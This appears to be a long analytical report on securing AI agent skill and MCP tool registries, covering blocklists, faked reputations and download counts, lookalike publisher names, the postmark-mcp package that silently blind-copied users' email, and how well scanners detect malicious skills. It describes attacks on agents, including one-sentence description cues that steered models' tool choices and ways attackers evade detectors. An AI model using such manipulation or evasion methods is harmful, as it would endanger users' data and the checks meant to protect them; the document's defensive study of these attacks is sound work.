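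Attackers tend to change their methods less often than their accounts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86%) used a fake requirement to install something else first. A rule that flags this pattern would have covered most of the campaign and the TradingView skills that appeared in May. It could also catch new accounts on their first attempt, before an account blocklist has any record of them. Like any behaviour rule, though, it would have to allow legitimate skills, including those that need a download.

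A blocklist entry has to reach the software that installs the tool, and removing the tool from one registry doesn't ensure that. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that a service that distributes Go modules could still supply malicious ones after GitHub had taken down their source code. Copies of Python packages also persist. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) identified more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors, which are servers that copy the PyPI package registry. Skills are even easier to copy, since many are only a few text files in a public repository.

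### Measuring the delay

To find out whether a blocklist is fast enough, a registry would have to record when each malicious tool appeared, when it became malicious, when it was first reported, when it was added to the list, and when users' software began to refuse it. Published figures usually cover only some of these dates. The registry would also need to count the separate machines that installed the tool while it was malicious, because the number of victims can't be worked out from displayed totals such as the 1.7 million on skills.sh.

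Such records would still leave out malware that nobody has found. A registry could correct for this by re-examining a random sample of old tools every few months, using what researchers had learned since. If the sample contained many malicious tools that had been available all along, the true delay would be much longer than the recorded one. The registry could measure the last step by listing a harmless dummy skill as malicious and timing how long different agents kept accepting it.

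Deterrence has to be measured differently, by how soon the same code, server or instructions reappear after a block and how many new accounts the attacker uses. ClawHub's increase in its minimum account age from 7 to 14 days could provide some evidence, but the registry introduced new scans in the same period, so the effect of the age rule is hard to isolate.

The most useful figure for a user deciding whether to rely on a blocklist would be the share of all installations that go to malicious tools not yet on the list. Suppose a registry has 10 million installations a month, and 20,000 of them, or one in 500, are of such tools. That rate would be acceptable for the hobbyist with $500 to lose, who can tolerate one in eleven, but not for the user with $50,000 to lose, who needs fewer than one in a thousand.

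## Whether a good reputation can be faked or taken over

A reputation score is useful only if independent people produced the record behind it and the publisher who earned that record also supplies the next release. An attacker can forge a record, earn one honestly and then harm the users it attracts, or take over someone else's. More than twenty years before anyone published a skill for AI agents, researchers had explained why this is hard to prevent.

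### One person with many names

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks in which strangers' computers store copies of one another's files. Five copies protect a file well only if they are on five different people's machines, but a computer on such a network sees only the names that others present. Douceur calls the forging of multiple names a Sybil attack. A computer could learn which names are distinct from a trusted authority, from its own tests or from other participants. He shows what goes wrong without the authority:

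1. The only direct way to show that two names belong to two parties is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve ten puzzles and pass as ten people. Harder puzzles would shut out the weakest participant.
2. Everyone has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can pass under one name, then use the same computer to pass under the next, without limit.
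3. Participants could instead accept anyone for whom, say, ten accepted names vouch. But an attacker who gets ten names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.
4. Participants also have to coordinate their tests with one another. If 1,000 honest participants test at different times, an attacker with the weakest computer allowed can present a different name to each group of ten and get 100 names accepted.

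Douceur concludes that no large network can meet these conditions in practice. A tool registry has a central authority, its operator, so forged identities aren't inevitable there. But somebody still has to check identities, and ClawHub relies largely on GitHub accounts for this. Douceur warns that a system relying on another party's identity checks can become insecure when that party changes them for unrelated reasons.

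### Why honest newcomers pay

A publisher with a bad reputation can also drop its name and start again under a new one. Snyk saw this on ClawHub, where attackers republished the same malicious skills under new author names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model the problem as a game. In each round, members of an online community are paired at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get one point each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other member loses one. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see how each name has behaved in the past, and in each round some members leave and newcomers replace them.

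If nobody can change names, members can keep one another honest by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If names are free, a member can cheat, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's argument then goes as follows:

1. To deter cheating, the community has to make starting again worse than keeping a good name.
2. Members can't tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so they have to treat both badly.
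3. They could avoid this by all punishing one another whenever anybody cheats, but then one malicious member or one honest mistake would ruin the community.
4. The least wasteful option is for established members to take advantage of newcomers some of the time, because part of what the newcomer loses then goes to somebody else. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". They prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

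In the model, if a tenth of the members leave each round, a member stays for ten rounds on average and could earn ten points if everyone cooperated. Dues reduce this by only about half a point, or 5%.

A new tool's dues are low rankings and warnings such as SmartScreen's. The proof suggests that a better scoring formula can't remove the cold-start problem as long as names are free. Friedman and Resnick also find that limiting newcomers to low-stakes dealings, as probation does, is less efficient than having them pay dues to established members. But it is unclear what a new connector publisher could usefully give an established one.

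Real registries have two problems that the model leaves out. Everyone in the game can see who cheated, but a user may never notice that a connector copies her mail. Small dues deter cheating in the game because it brings only one extra point, whereas the publisher of a free connector may earn nothing by being honest and a great deal from one theft.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would have to exceed the $1,200 that the malicious connector in the earlier example earned in a day. A developer who makes a connector for an obscure accounting program would be unlikely to pay that much. Friedman and Resnick make the same objection, that a fee high enough to deter rich people would exclude poor people.

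They propose instead that an intermediary check who each person is and issue one permanent pseudonym per community. The intermediary can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify a pseudonym without learning what it is. Honest newcomers would then not have to pay dues and could keep their real names private. But the scheme needs someone to run a trusted authority, which Douceur's networks lack.

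### Inflated counts and lookalike names

One person could once inflate a skill's download count on ClawHub without using extra identities, because the registry didn't check for repeated downloads by the same person. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, published a skill with a simulated backdoor and told The Stack that he had raised its count to more than 4,000, making it the registry's most downloaded skill. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a serious flaw of the same kind that would have let any attacker put a skill at the top of ClawHub's search results, which favoured skills with more downloads. Both were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the counts were unreliable, but not how often criminals forged them.

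A tool can also look popular because it belongs to a popular collection. AIR, another security company, built a test skill called brand-landingpage that only collected the user's email address. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR submitted it to a collection of 156 skills that already had around 36,000 GitHub stars. The Hacker News (2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram, so nobody can tell how many users chose it because of the stars.

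Publisher names can mislead in the same way. A plugin called @openclaw/security-gate appears to come from OpenClaw. npm lets only members of an organisation publish under its name, and ClawHub's guidelines contained the same rule, but HEAL Security reports that ClawHub didn't enforce it consistently. Of the 1,508 plugins in the catalogue, 557 had an owner's name as a prefix, and 23 of these used OpenClaw's or ClawHub's name but belonged to 15 unrelated accounts. By 19 June 2026, ClawHub had removed all 23 from its listings and added a procedure for disputes. Manifold Security reviewed the plugins and found no malicious code, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. Any of their owners could still have added some in an update. A registry can prevent this by checking at publication that the publisher owns the name, as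 the official MCP Registry does.

Being listed in several catalogues can also look like independent approval. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers and appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues. As in Douceur's problem of the five copies, if three catalogues list a tool because each copied the same repository, a user has no more evidence than if one had listed it.

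### Changing what agents find and choose

An attacker may be able to attract agents to a skill just by changing its description. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested this on copies of 100 ClawHub skills, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. They changed only the text of each skill's main file and ran the tests outside the public registry.

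The first tests were about search. Many registries turn the query and each skill's text into lists of numbers and rank the skills by how similar their numbers are to the query's. The researchers added about 20 words or word fragments to each skill, roughly 1% of its length, chosen by testing many options and keeping those that raised the similarity. With OpenAI's search model, the altered skill scored higher than the original 86% of the time.

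Saha and colleagues report that 80% of the altered skills reached the top ten search results, but each competed with only the top 20 skills in its category, so about half would have got there by chance. The effect was larger for the top three, which 56% reached, compared with about 15% by chance. Additions chosen using one search model worked much less well on another, and in some tests the altered skills ranked no better than chance. A registry might therefore make the attack harder by not revealing its exact similarity scores.

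The researchers then used a formula modelled on ClawHub's, which also counts downloads. When they gave the altered skills 579 downloads, the average for a random sample of 3,000 skills, the altered skills beat the baseline 74% of the time. Altered skills with no downloads beat newly published ones 94% of the time at launch, but only 40% after an hour, when the new skills had gathered some downloads. A popularity score can therefore limit this attack, but only if attackers can't fake downloads. Even a modest number of fake downloads would be valuable, because the formula uses the logarithm of downloads, so a skill's score rises as much from its first 579 as from the next 336,000 or so.

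In a further experiment, the researchers added one sentence to a skill's description, such as a claim that it was trustworthy, actively maintained or unusually capable, or a direct cue to choose it. They then had agents choose between the original and the altered copy, which did exactly the same thing. Four models made 2,000 choices each and picked the altered copy 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Exaggerated claims of ability and direct cues worked best, but unsupported claims of maintenance and trustworthiness also helped.

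The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, and newer ones might be less susceptible. Choosing between two otherwise identical skills also exaggerates the effect of wording, since real alternatives differ in other ways. An agent's maker could reduce the problem by having ordinary software apply a score threshold before the model receives any descriptions.

### postmark-mcp

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own MCP server on npm. But the official server's code was public on GitHub, and Koi found that the package's developer had copied it and uploaded it to npm under the same name.

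The first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which put an address at giftshop.club in the BCC field of outgoing messages. Koi thinks the domain was another of the developer's projects. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the code of a later version, in which the line affects ordinary messages but not those made from a template. After sending a message, the tool reported success and named only the intended recipient, so the agent had no sign of the extra copy. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package without replying. Copies that people had already installed continued to send blind copies of their mail.

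The package was harmless for about two days, with a new version every few hours, and then malicious for about eight days. It had disappeared from npm by 25 September. Snyk's timeline dates the first version to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News dates version 1.0.16, the first malicious one, to 17 September. These dates don't support Koi's use of the case as an example of a tool that can be "completely legitimate for months".

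These dates show a weakness in any score based on the number of releases, because a publisher can make as many releases as he likes in an afternoon. Under the beta formula, 15 clean releases earn 0.94, which is enough for the hobbyist to accept the package. If the formula counted clean days instead, two days would earn only 0.75, and the hobbyist would refuse it.

Koi reports that postmark-mcp had 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Both can be right, because the package was available for only about ten days. Koi guesses that a fifth of the downloads were in active use, at about 300 organisations that together sent 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. That guess may be much too high, because automated systems may account for most of the downloads, perhaps nearly all. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes a test package whose new versions changed only the version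 number but still drew about 136 downloads each on average. At that rate, 18 versions would attract about 2,400 downloads, well above postmark-mcp's total.

The developer's reputation was more substantial. His npm account had 31 other packages, and Koi describes him as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. A score based only on the publisher would probably have rated him well. So postmark-mcp shows that an established developer can turn against his users, and that a long list of releases can be nearly worthless as a sign of trustworthiness. It is weak evidence that attackers spend months building trust in a tool, although people often describe the case that way.

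### A record with a new owner

A good record keeps its value when someone else takes control of it. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people sell their names to less capable successors. Names still carry some information in that market, but less than if nobody could sell them.

A skill's reputation can be taken over because its registry listing may only point to a code repository. Whoever controls the repository decides what the next user receives, while the listing can keep its old installation count. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, reports that 925 skills already in use were taken over through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR calls this "SkillJacking".

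AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and advertises both in the same post, so it benefits if companies distrust the public registries. Its figure also doesn't measure harm, because it counts agents whether or not they had fetched the new contents, and an agent with a local copy isn't in danger until it does. But this attack route is well established in ordinary software, as the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises showed.

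### Four replies

Supporters of reputation scores can answer these attacks by changing what the score counts:

| Reply | Forged signals | Reputation earned, then spent | Reputation taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ratings and installs by the cost of the identity behind them | Makes forgery expensive | Little help, since the publisher needs only one real identity | No help |
| Discount young histories | Stops sudden bursts, but not accounts prepared in advance | Would have held back postmark-mcp, but not a patient attacker | No help, since the history is old |
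| Score each release afresh | Stops forged counts from carrying over to new releases | Works if somebody examines the change | Works if somebody examines the change |
| Require verified publishers | Stops lookalike names, but not forged counts | Makes the publisher easier to trace | Works if a new owner has to verify again, but not if the attacker controls the old account |

Weighting downloads by how much it costs to create an identity would have made O'Reilly's demonstration much harder. If the registry counted only one download per account, and each account cost $5 to create, 4,000 forged downloads would cost $20,000. But users would have to log in for their installations to count, and the registry would know what each of them had installed. Identities that cost more to create are also more attractive to steal.

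Discounting short histories is easy, and Friedman and Resnick's proof suggests that some version of it is unavoidable while names are free. A 30-day wait would have outlasted postmark-mcp, which was gone from npm within about ten days. But an attacker can publish fifty harmless tools today and leave them alone for a month. The delay barely hinders him, while the honest developer of the accounting connector loses a month of users. A registry could count only the days on which people used a tool, but it would then need a measure of use that publishers can't forge.

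Scoring each release from scratch addresses a problem common to postmark-mcp and repository takeovers, that old evidence is a poor guide to new code. Applied strictly, though, it discards nearly all of a tool's history, as SmartScreen does with unsigned programs. A more moderate rule would keep the old score unless the owner, the signing key or the requested access had changed. That could catch a repository with a new owner, but postmark-mcp 1.0.16 would have passed, because the same developer published it for the same purpose. Only comparing the two versions would have revealed the new email address, and comparing every version amounts to reviewing the code.

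Verification would have shown that postmark-mcp didn't come from Postmark. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the developer from publishing, since he was apparently using his real name and could have passed verification as himself. Users would still have had to notice that the verified name wasn't Postmark's.

Reputation can still help against the attacks that registries have seen most often. The ClawHavoc attackers uploaded hundreds of skills without needing to build a good record first. A score that gives new accounts low ratings might have stopped many of those skills. Attackers would then have a reason to forge, earn or steal reputations, and how much protection remained would depend on how difficult or expensive that was.

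A registry could use its own records to measure how well its scores separate malicious tools from harmless ones. For every tool later confirmed as malicious, it could calculate the score the tool would have had just before each installation, and compare these scores with those of harmless tools installed on the same day. If a threshold that admitted 95% of harmless installations also admitted most of the malicious ones, the score would be of little use. Sorting the failures by how each tool got its good score would show which countermeasure to try first. To identify takeovers, the registry would need to record each time the owner of a listed repository changed, and check what the new owner published.

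A registry could test whether forged download counts attract victims by hiding the counts from a random half of its users and checking whether they choose different tools from the other half. The most important test would be whether malicious publishers adapt after the registry starts enforcing a score. If they switched to older accounts with longer clean histories within a few months, and reached as many users as before, the score would only have delayed them.

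## Whether review can tell malicious tools from useful ones

A skill that prepares a user for meetings and a skill that steals the user's mail both read that mail. Blocklists, reputation scores and allowlists all depend on telling such skills apart. Registries have tens of thousands of skills to examine, so they leave most of this work to software.

### Six detectors and 1,477 skills

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six programs that look for malicious skills, four used by public registries and two from the community. ClawHub's own moderation engine and the community's skillscan-security use fixed rules to search for patterns such as reading a password and then contacting the network. Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector also use rules, and can have a language model read the skill too. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and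 the community's skill-vetter have an agent read the files and write a report. The researchers ran each program that uses a language model with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4 in turn.

The skills came from seven datasets. Researchers had written the skills in five of them for testing, and the other two held skills that earlier studies had found in registries and labelled malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked the registry skills by hand. They called a skill malicious if its author meant to harm the user, suspicious if the intent was unclear, risky if an honest author had made something dangerous, and benign otherwise. They removed duplicates from one registry set, which reduced it from 703 skills to 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. In the other set, they confirmed 95 of 157.

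They left the suspicious and risky skills out of the test, because the detectors have no separate categories for them. This makes the test easier than a registry's real work, in which unclear cases keep turning up. That left 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, or 1,477 in all. (The paper's abstract gives 1,147, but the datasets and the results both add up to 1,477, so the smaller number is probably a slip.)

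| Detector | Language model | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's moderation engine | None | 92.6% | 0% |

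Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 did best on a measure that combines both kinds of error, missing malicious skills and flagging benign ones. Skill-scanner, also with Qwen3.6, was the best detector in use at a registry. It missed slightly fewer malicious skills than skill-vetter but flagged nearly three times as many benign ones. Spending more didn't help. Checking a skill with skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6 and about 51 cents with GPT-5.4, which flagged nearly five times as many benign skills. ClawHub's engine never blocked a benign skill, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones, so ClawHub depends heavily on the other scanners it runs.

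### Why the detectors make mistakes

Yang and colleagues traced 2,790 of the findings behind the false alarms. More than a third concerned access to passwords, keys or local files. For example, a skill called clawcall makes phone calls for its user through a paid service. One detector blocked it for sending its API key, a password that identifies the customer, to the company that issued the key, which is how every paid service works. Another fifth concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit, which is a weakness in the skill but not evidence of malice.

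Wording also caused false alarms. One skill told the agent "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" only to keep a long job moving, but a detector flagged the instruction as an attempt to get around the user's control. In 6% of the findings, the detector couldn't read the whole skill and treated that as a reason to block it.

Honest publishers have to check scanner reports one by one, because some are false alarms and others identify real problems. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a public library of skills for research, reports that a scanner flagged critical problems in 11 of them. The publisher's own check showed that three of the scanner's rules flag any skill that reads its own API key and calls its own service. A fourth rule, also meant to detect data theft, had found a real problem, which the publisher fixed.

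When rule-based detectors missed an attack, it was mostly because no rule covered it or because the skill gave its instructions in ordinary prose. Detectors that used a language model identified the attack but let the skill through anyway in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the detector. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models, the agent dismissed malicious instructions because the skill contained no executable code, even though the instructions could send the user elsewhere to get some. In another case, it detected that a skill would download and run unverified code and advised the user to remove that step, but passed the skill with the step still in it.

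Some of these errors are easy to correct. Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter not to dismiss attacks for such reasons and not to treat ordinary behaviour as an attack. On 300 new skills from one dataset, the version using GPT-5.4 flagged about 9 of the 150 benign skills, down from 66, and missed about 6 of the malicious ones, down from 11.

A detector can also give different verdicts on the same skill. The researchers ran the detectors three times with Qwen3.6 on the smaller set of registry skills. AI-Infra-Guard's verdicts varied between runs for 64% of the skills, and skill-vetter's for 33%. If a registry runs a new scan on every upload, an attacker whose skill fails could keep uploading it until it passes.

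### One scanner, several error rates

A scanner's false-positive rate in one test is a poor guide to its rate in another. Cisco's scanner, combined with a language model, flagged between 17% and 18% of the benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test. It flagged 54% in *SkillSentry* (2026) and 40 of 60 in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026). Both of these papers come from developers of rival detectors, who had some reason to welcome a poor result for Cisco, and the scanner versions and language models may have differed between tests. Still, a registry can't tell from these results whether the scanner would flag a sixth of its benign skills or two thirds.

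The share of malicious skills that a reviewer misses can also vary widely between benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' main test, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 7.0% of malicious skills. On SkillSafetyBench, which they hadn't used before, the same combination missed about 109 of 154, or 71%. With the improved instructions, it missed slightly more, about 114.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined 9,740 skills from public datasets and trained simple programs to recognise malicious ones by their text. The best program scored 0.932 out of 1 on a random share of the same skills, but only 0.665 on datasets it had never seen. On the unseen datasets, it caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. The ready-made scanners they tried either flagged many benign skills or missed most of the malicious ones, and no detector did well on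 both counts.

This is probably because each dataset has its own style, which a program can learn instead of the difference between harmful and useful skills. *SkillScreen* (2026), for example, presents a detector with low error rates on most of its test skills, but in one test the detector was nearly certain that every benign skill from a benchmark called SkillFortifyBench was malicious. Those skills are very short, and each contains one block of commands and a comment marking it as part of the benchmark. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, which introduced the benchmark, reports no false positives on it for its own analyser. Collecting only real attacks doesn't solve the problem, because most of the malicious skills found so far come from a few large campaigns that repeat one method, according to *MalSkillBench*.

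Yang and colleagues collected usable SkillSpector reports for 84,560 skills from ClawHub's published audits. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of those skills, whereas in the controlled test it had flagged at most 22.2% of benign skills. If about 1% of ClawHub's skills are malicious, as the count by Zhao and colleagues in April suggests, at least 97% of these warnings are about skills that aren't malicious. A user would have to give up nearly half the registry to benefit from the few correct warnings.

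### Why scanners disagree

SkillSpector's warnings seem less absurd when read as signs of risk rather than accusations, which is how Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, describe them. They compared SkillSpector with VirusTotal and a rule-based scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills at the end of May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned.

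VirusTotal's antivirus engines can find a known password stealer inside a skill, but a sentence telling the agent to forward the user's mail isn't a known piece of malware. SkillSpector reads the instructions and the abilities that the skill declares, and estimates what an agent could do with them. It would notice the sentence about the mail, but could easily pass a skill with harmless instructions and a stolen-password program among its files. The difference shows when the results are sorted by ClawHub's final verdict:

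| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

A simple vote among the scanners would therefore work badly. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub called malicious, so blocking a skill only when all three scanners flagged it would have stopped at most 14 of them. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would have removed more than half the registry and still missed 50 of the 206.

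*AgentTrap* (2026) found an even larger gap between detection methods on skills written for a test. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious skills, while a language model that read the files flagged 80 of them and 2 of 50 benign ones. The attacks were probably not in any antivirus engine's records, so VirusTotal had little to match them against.

Koc and colleagues' table can't show which scanner is right because its verdicts come from ClawHub's automated reviewer, which is nearly always the language model GPT-5.5. SkillSpector also uses a language model, and their verdicts may match because both models make the same mistakes. The researchers suggest having people judge the disputed skills but haven't published any human judgments yet.

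The verdicts also cover several kinds of problem. ClawHub called one browser-automation skill malicious because it openly helps agents get past CAPTCHAs, although the person who installs it may come to no harm. It called a remote control for Roku televisions suspicious because the skill could also take commands through Telegram, a feature that its publisher, a known OpenClaw maintainer, hadn't properly explained. The television's owner would want to know about that feature, but it is weak evidence of the publisher's intentions.

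A skill that looks suspicious on its own can look reasonable alongside the project it came from. For example, a skill that reads server passwords makes more sense in a project for managing servers. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) also found that scanners disagreed about skills on skills.sh, where at least one of five scanners flagged 8,402 of 27,111 skills and all five flagged 33. They then took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had raised serious concerns and had a language model compare each skill with its GitHub project. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

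That figure is probably too optimistic. Two people checked 18 of the projects and found all of them benign, but even if a tenth of the projects were malicious, a sample of 18 would include none of those about 15% of the time. An attacker can also copy a real project along with its documentation, as the developer of postmark-mcp did. And the method can't be used on ClawHub, because it hosts skills directly, with no project around them.

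### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are right depends on how common malicious skills are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in January 2026. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 skills with suspicious features.
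2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, for up to 60 seconds at a time. In 762 cases they recorded suspicious behaviour.
3. Two researchers examined the 762 separately, settled their few disagreements together, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills, 16 of them malicious, and uses a detector with skill-vetter's error rates of 7.0% and 6.3%. The detector catches about 15 of the 16. It also flags 6.3% of the 9,984 harmless skills, which is about 629. Only 15 of its 644 flags, or about 2%, are right. The other rows repeat the calculation for higher shares:

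| Share malicious | Source of the share | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Chance that a passed skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Liu and colleagues, two registries | 15 | 629 | 2% | 1 in 8,350 |
| 0.3% | Koc and colleagues, automated verdicts | 28 | 628 | 4% | 1 in 4,450 |
| 0.95% | Zhao and colleagues, April snapshot | 88 | 624 | 12% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 12% | Koi, ClawHub during ClawHavoc | 1,116 | 554 | 67% | 1 in 99 |

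The same detector's flags are therefore correct one time in fifty in a quiet month and two times in three during an attack. Its clean results are more useful than its flags. The user with $50,000 to lose, who can accept a risk of about one in a thousand, should refuse unchecked skills even when only 0.16% (one in 625) are malicious. If the detector passes a skill, the risk falls to one in 8,350 and she can install it. During a campaign like ClawHavoc, a clean result isn't enough for her, but it is enough for the hobbyist, who can accept a risk of one in eleven.

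All of this assumes that the error rates hold outside the test. If the detector missed 71% of malicious skills, as skill-vetter did on SkillSafetyBench, a passed skill would carry a risk of about one in 870 even at the lowest share, and the careful user would have to refuse again. Attackers can deliberately raise the miss rate by disguising harmful steps as ordinary setup, hiding them in files that scanners skip, or dividing them among several skills.

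The lowest share is uncertain. Yang and colleagues later confirmed only 95 of the 157 skills as malicious, judged 34 benign and left out 28 as risky or unclear. With 95 malicious skills, the share falls to about 0.1%, and little more than one flag in a hundred is correct. But Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound. They re-examined a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 93% contained triggers that hadn't gone off in the container. If every candidate with such triggers were malicious, the share would be about 4%. That seems much too high, since most of the skills that had behaved suspiciously but weren't confirmed as malicious in manual review turned out to be legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs.

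If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a detector must flag no more than about 0.15% of harmless skills for half its flags to be right. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that its own detector flagged 1.13% of 1,500 harmless skills, compared with 17.4% and 50.4% for two others. Even a rate of 1.13% would produce about 113 false alarms in a pool of 10,000 skills, of which 16 would be malicious.

*MalSkills* (2026) suggests that the lower rate is possible. Its detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious. The 220 false alarms come to about 0.15% of the collection. However, nobody knows how many malicious skills the detector missed, and a detector can avoid false alarms by flagging only the most obvious cases. It did find 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already scan or check their skills, so it wasn't just repeating what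 other scanners had caught.

### What app stores and extension stores have learned

App stores have reviewed software from third-party developers for much longer. In its transparency report for 2024, Apple counted about 7.8 million app submissions and 1.9 million rejections. Google says it kept 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million the year before.

The companies reject many apps, but these figures don't measure how well review detects malicious ones. Apple also rejects apps for crashing or for poor design, and one app can be rejected several times. The fall in Google's figure could mean that fewer people tried to publish bad apps or that Google caught fewer of them. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many malicious apps the reviewers approved.

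*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) examined the apps installed on 12 million Android devices. Google Play supplied 87% of all installations but only 67% of the unwanted ones, a category that includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware. Other app markets supplied 5.7% of installations and more than 10% of the unwanted ones, so an app from one of them was more than twice as likely to be unwanted as an app from Google Play. Review probably explains part of the difference, but people who use other markets may also be looking for riskier apps, such as pirated games. Google Play still supplied most of the unwanted apps despite its checks, because nearly everyone uses it.

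Malicious browser extensions can survive review for a long time. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) found in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* that extensions containing malware had stayed in Google's store for 380 days on average. That average covers only the extensions Google eventually caught. Koc and colleagues cite other research in which many rule-breaking extensions resembled previously vetted ones, a resemblance that a simple comparison with old cases might have revealed. They also cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant that found weak vetting.

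Reviewers can also approve an app that is harmless during review but becomes harmful later. In 2013, researchers got an app called Jekyll through Apple's review and showed that they could later make it attack its users.

### What people add to the scanners

A human reviewer can consider what a tool is for. She can see that clawcall has to send its key to the phone service, and she can ask the publisher of the Roku skill about Telegram. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk recommend that registries hold back any skill with a critical finding until someone has reviewed it. But their own scanner reported critical findings in 534 of 3,984 skills, and they didn't have time to review everything it flagged.

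The main difficulty for a registry is time. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each of the 644 flagged skills in the example, she will spend 161 hours, or about four working weeks, to find 15 malicious ones, and she will have to start again when the next 10,000 skills arrive. A company with a dozen tools on its allowlist can skip the scanner and have somebody read all twelve carefully. That person also knows things a registry's reviewers can't, such as whether the accounts team has any use for a tool that reads its mail.

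People don't always agree either. Liu's two reviewers gave the same answer 94.5% of the time, but they had written the definition of malice together. When Yang and colleagues applied their own definition to the same 157 skills, they disagreed with the label on 62 (39%). All 157 disappeared from the registries after Liu and colleagues reported them, which Liu's team regards as independent confirmation. But an operator who receives a report from security researchers has little reason to defend an unknown skill and may remove it to be safe. An honest publisher could lose a listing this way even if no one made an obvious mistake.

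### A better test

To find out how good review is, a registry could have several people label a sample of its skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, and publish how often they disagreed. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a random sample of a thousand would include only one or two malicious ones. The registry could instead have people examine a large share of the flagged skills and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to match the whole catalogue. Koc and colleagues propose concentrating on disputed skills, which would improve the labels but give misleading error rates without such weighting.

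Undetected attacks can't be counted directly, so estimating how many review misses takes a separate test. With the operator's consent, outsiders could submit skills that imitate attacks but do no damage, and count how many get through. The people writing these skills shouldn't have seen the detectors' rules, and the registry's reviewers shouldn't know which skills are tests. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the error rates still hold as methods change.

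The results would matter most during an attack. If 12% of skills are malicious, the user with $50,000 to lose can rely on a clean verdict only if review misses fewer than about 0.7% of the malicious ones, which is a tenth of skill-vetter's best overall result.

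## Whether an approval still holds after a tool changes

A reviewer who approves a calendar connector on Monday has approved only the code she read that day, and by Friday the agent may be loading different code under the same name. The usual precaution is pinning, which ties an approval to one exact version. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* advises users to put the version number in the command that starts a server, because "a pinned version cannot be silently swapped underneath." This is broadly true of the package itself, but a tool also depends on things outside its package.

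### Four kinds of change

Suppose a company approves version 1.4.2 of the connector and pins it.

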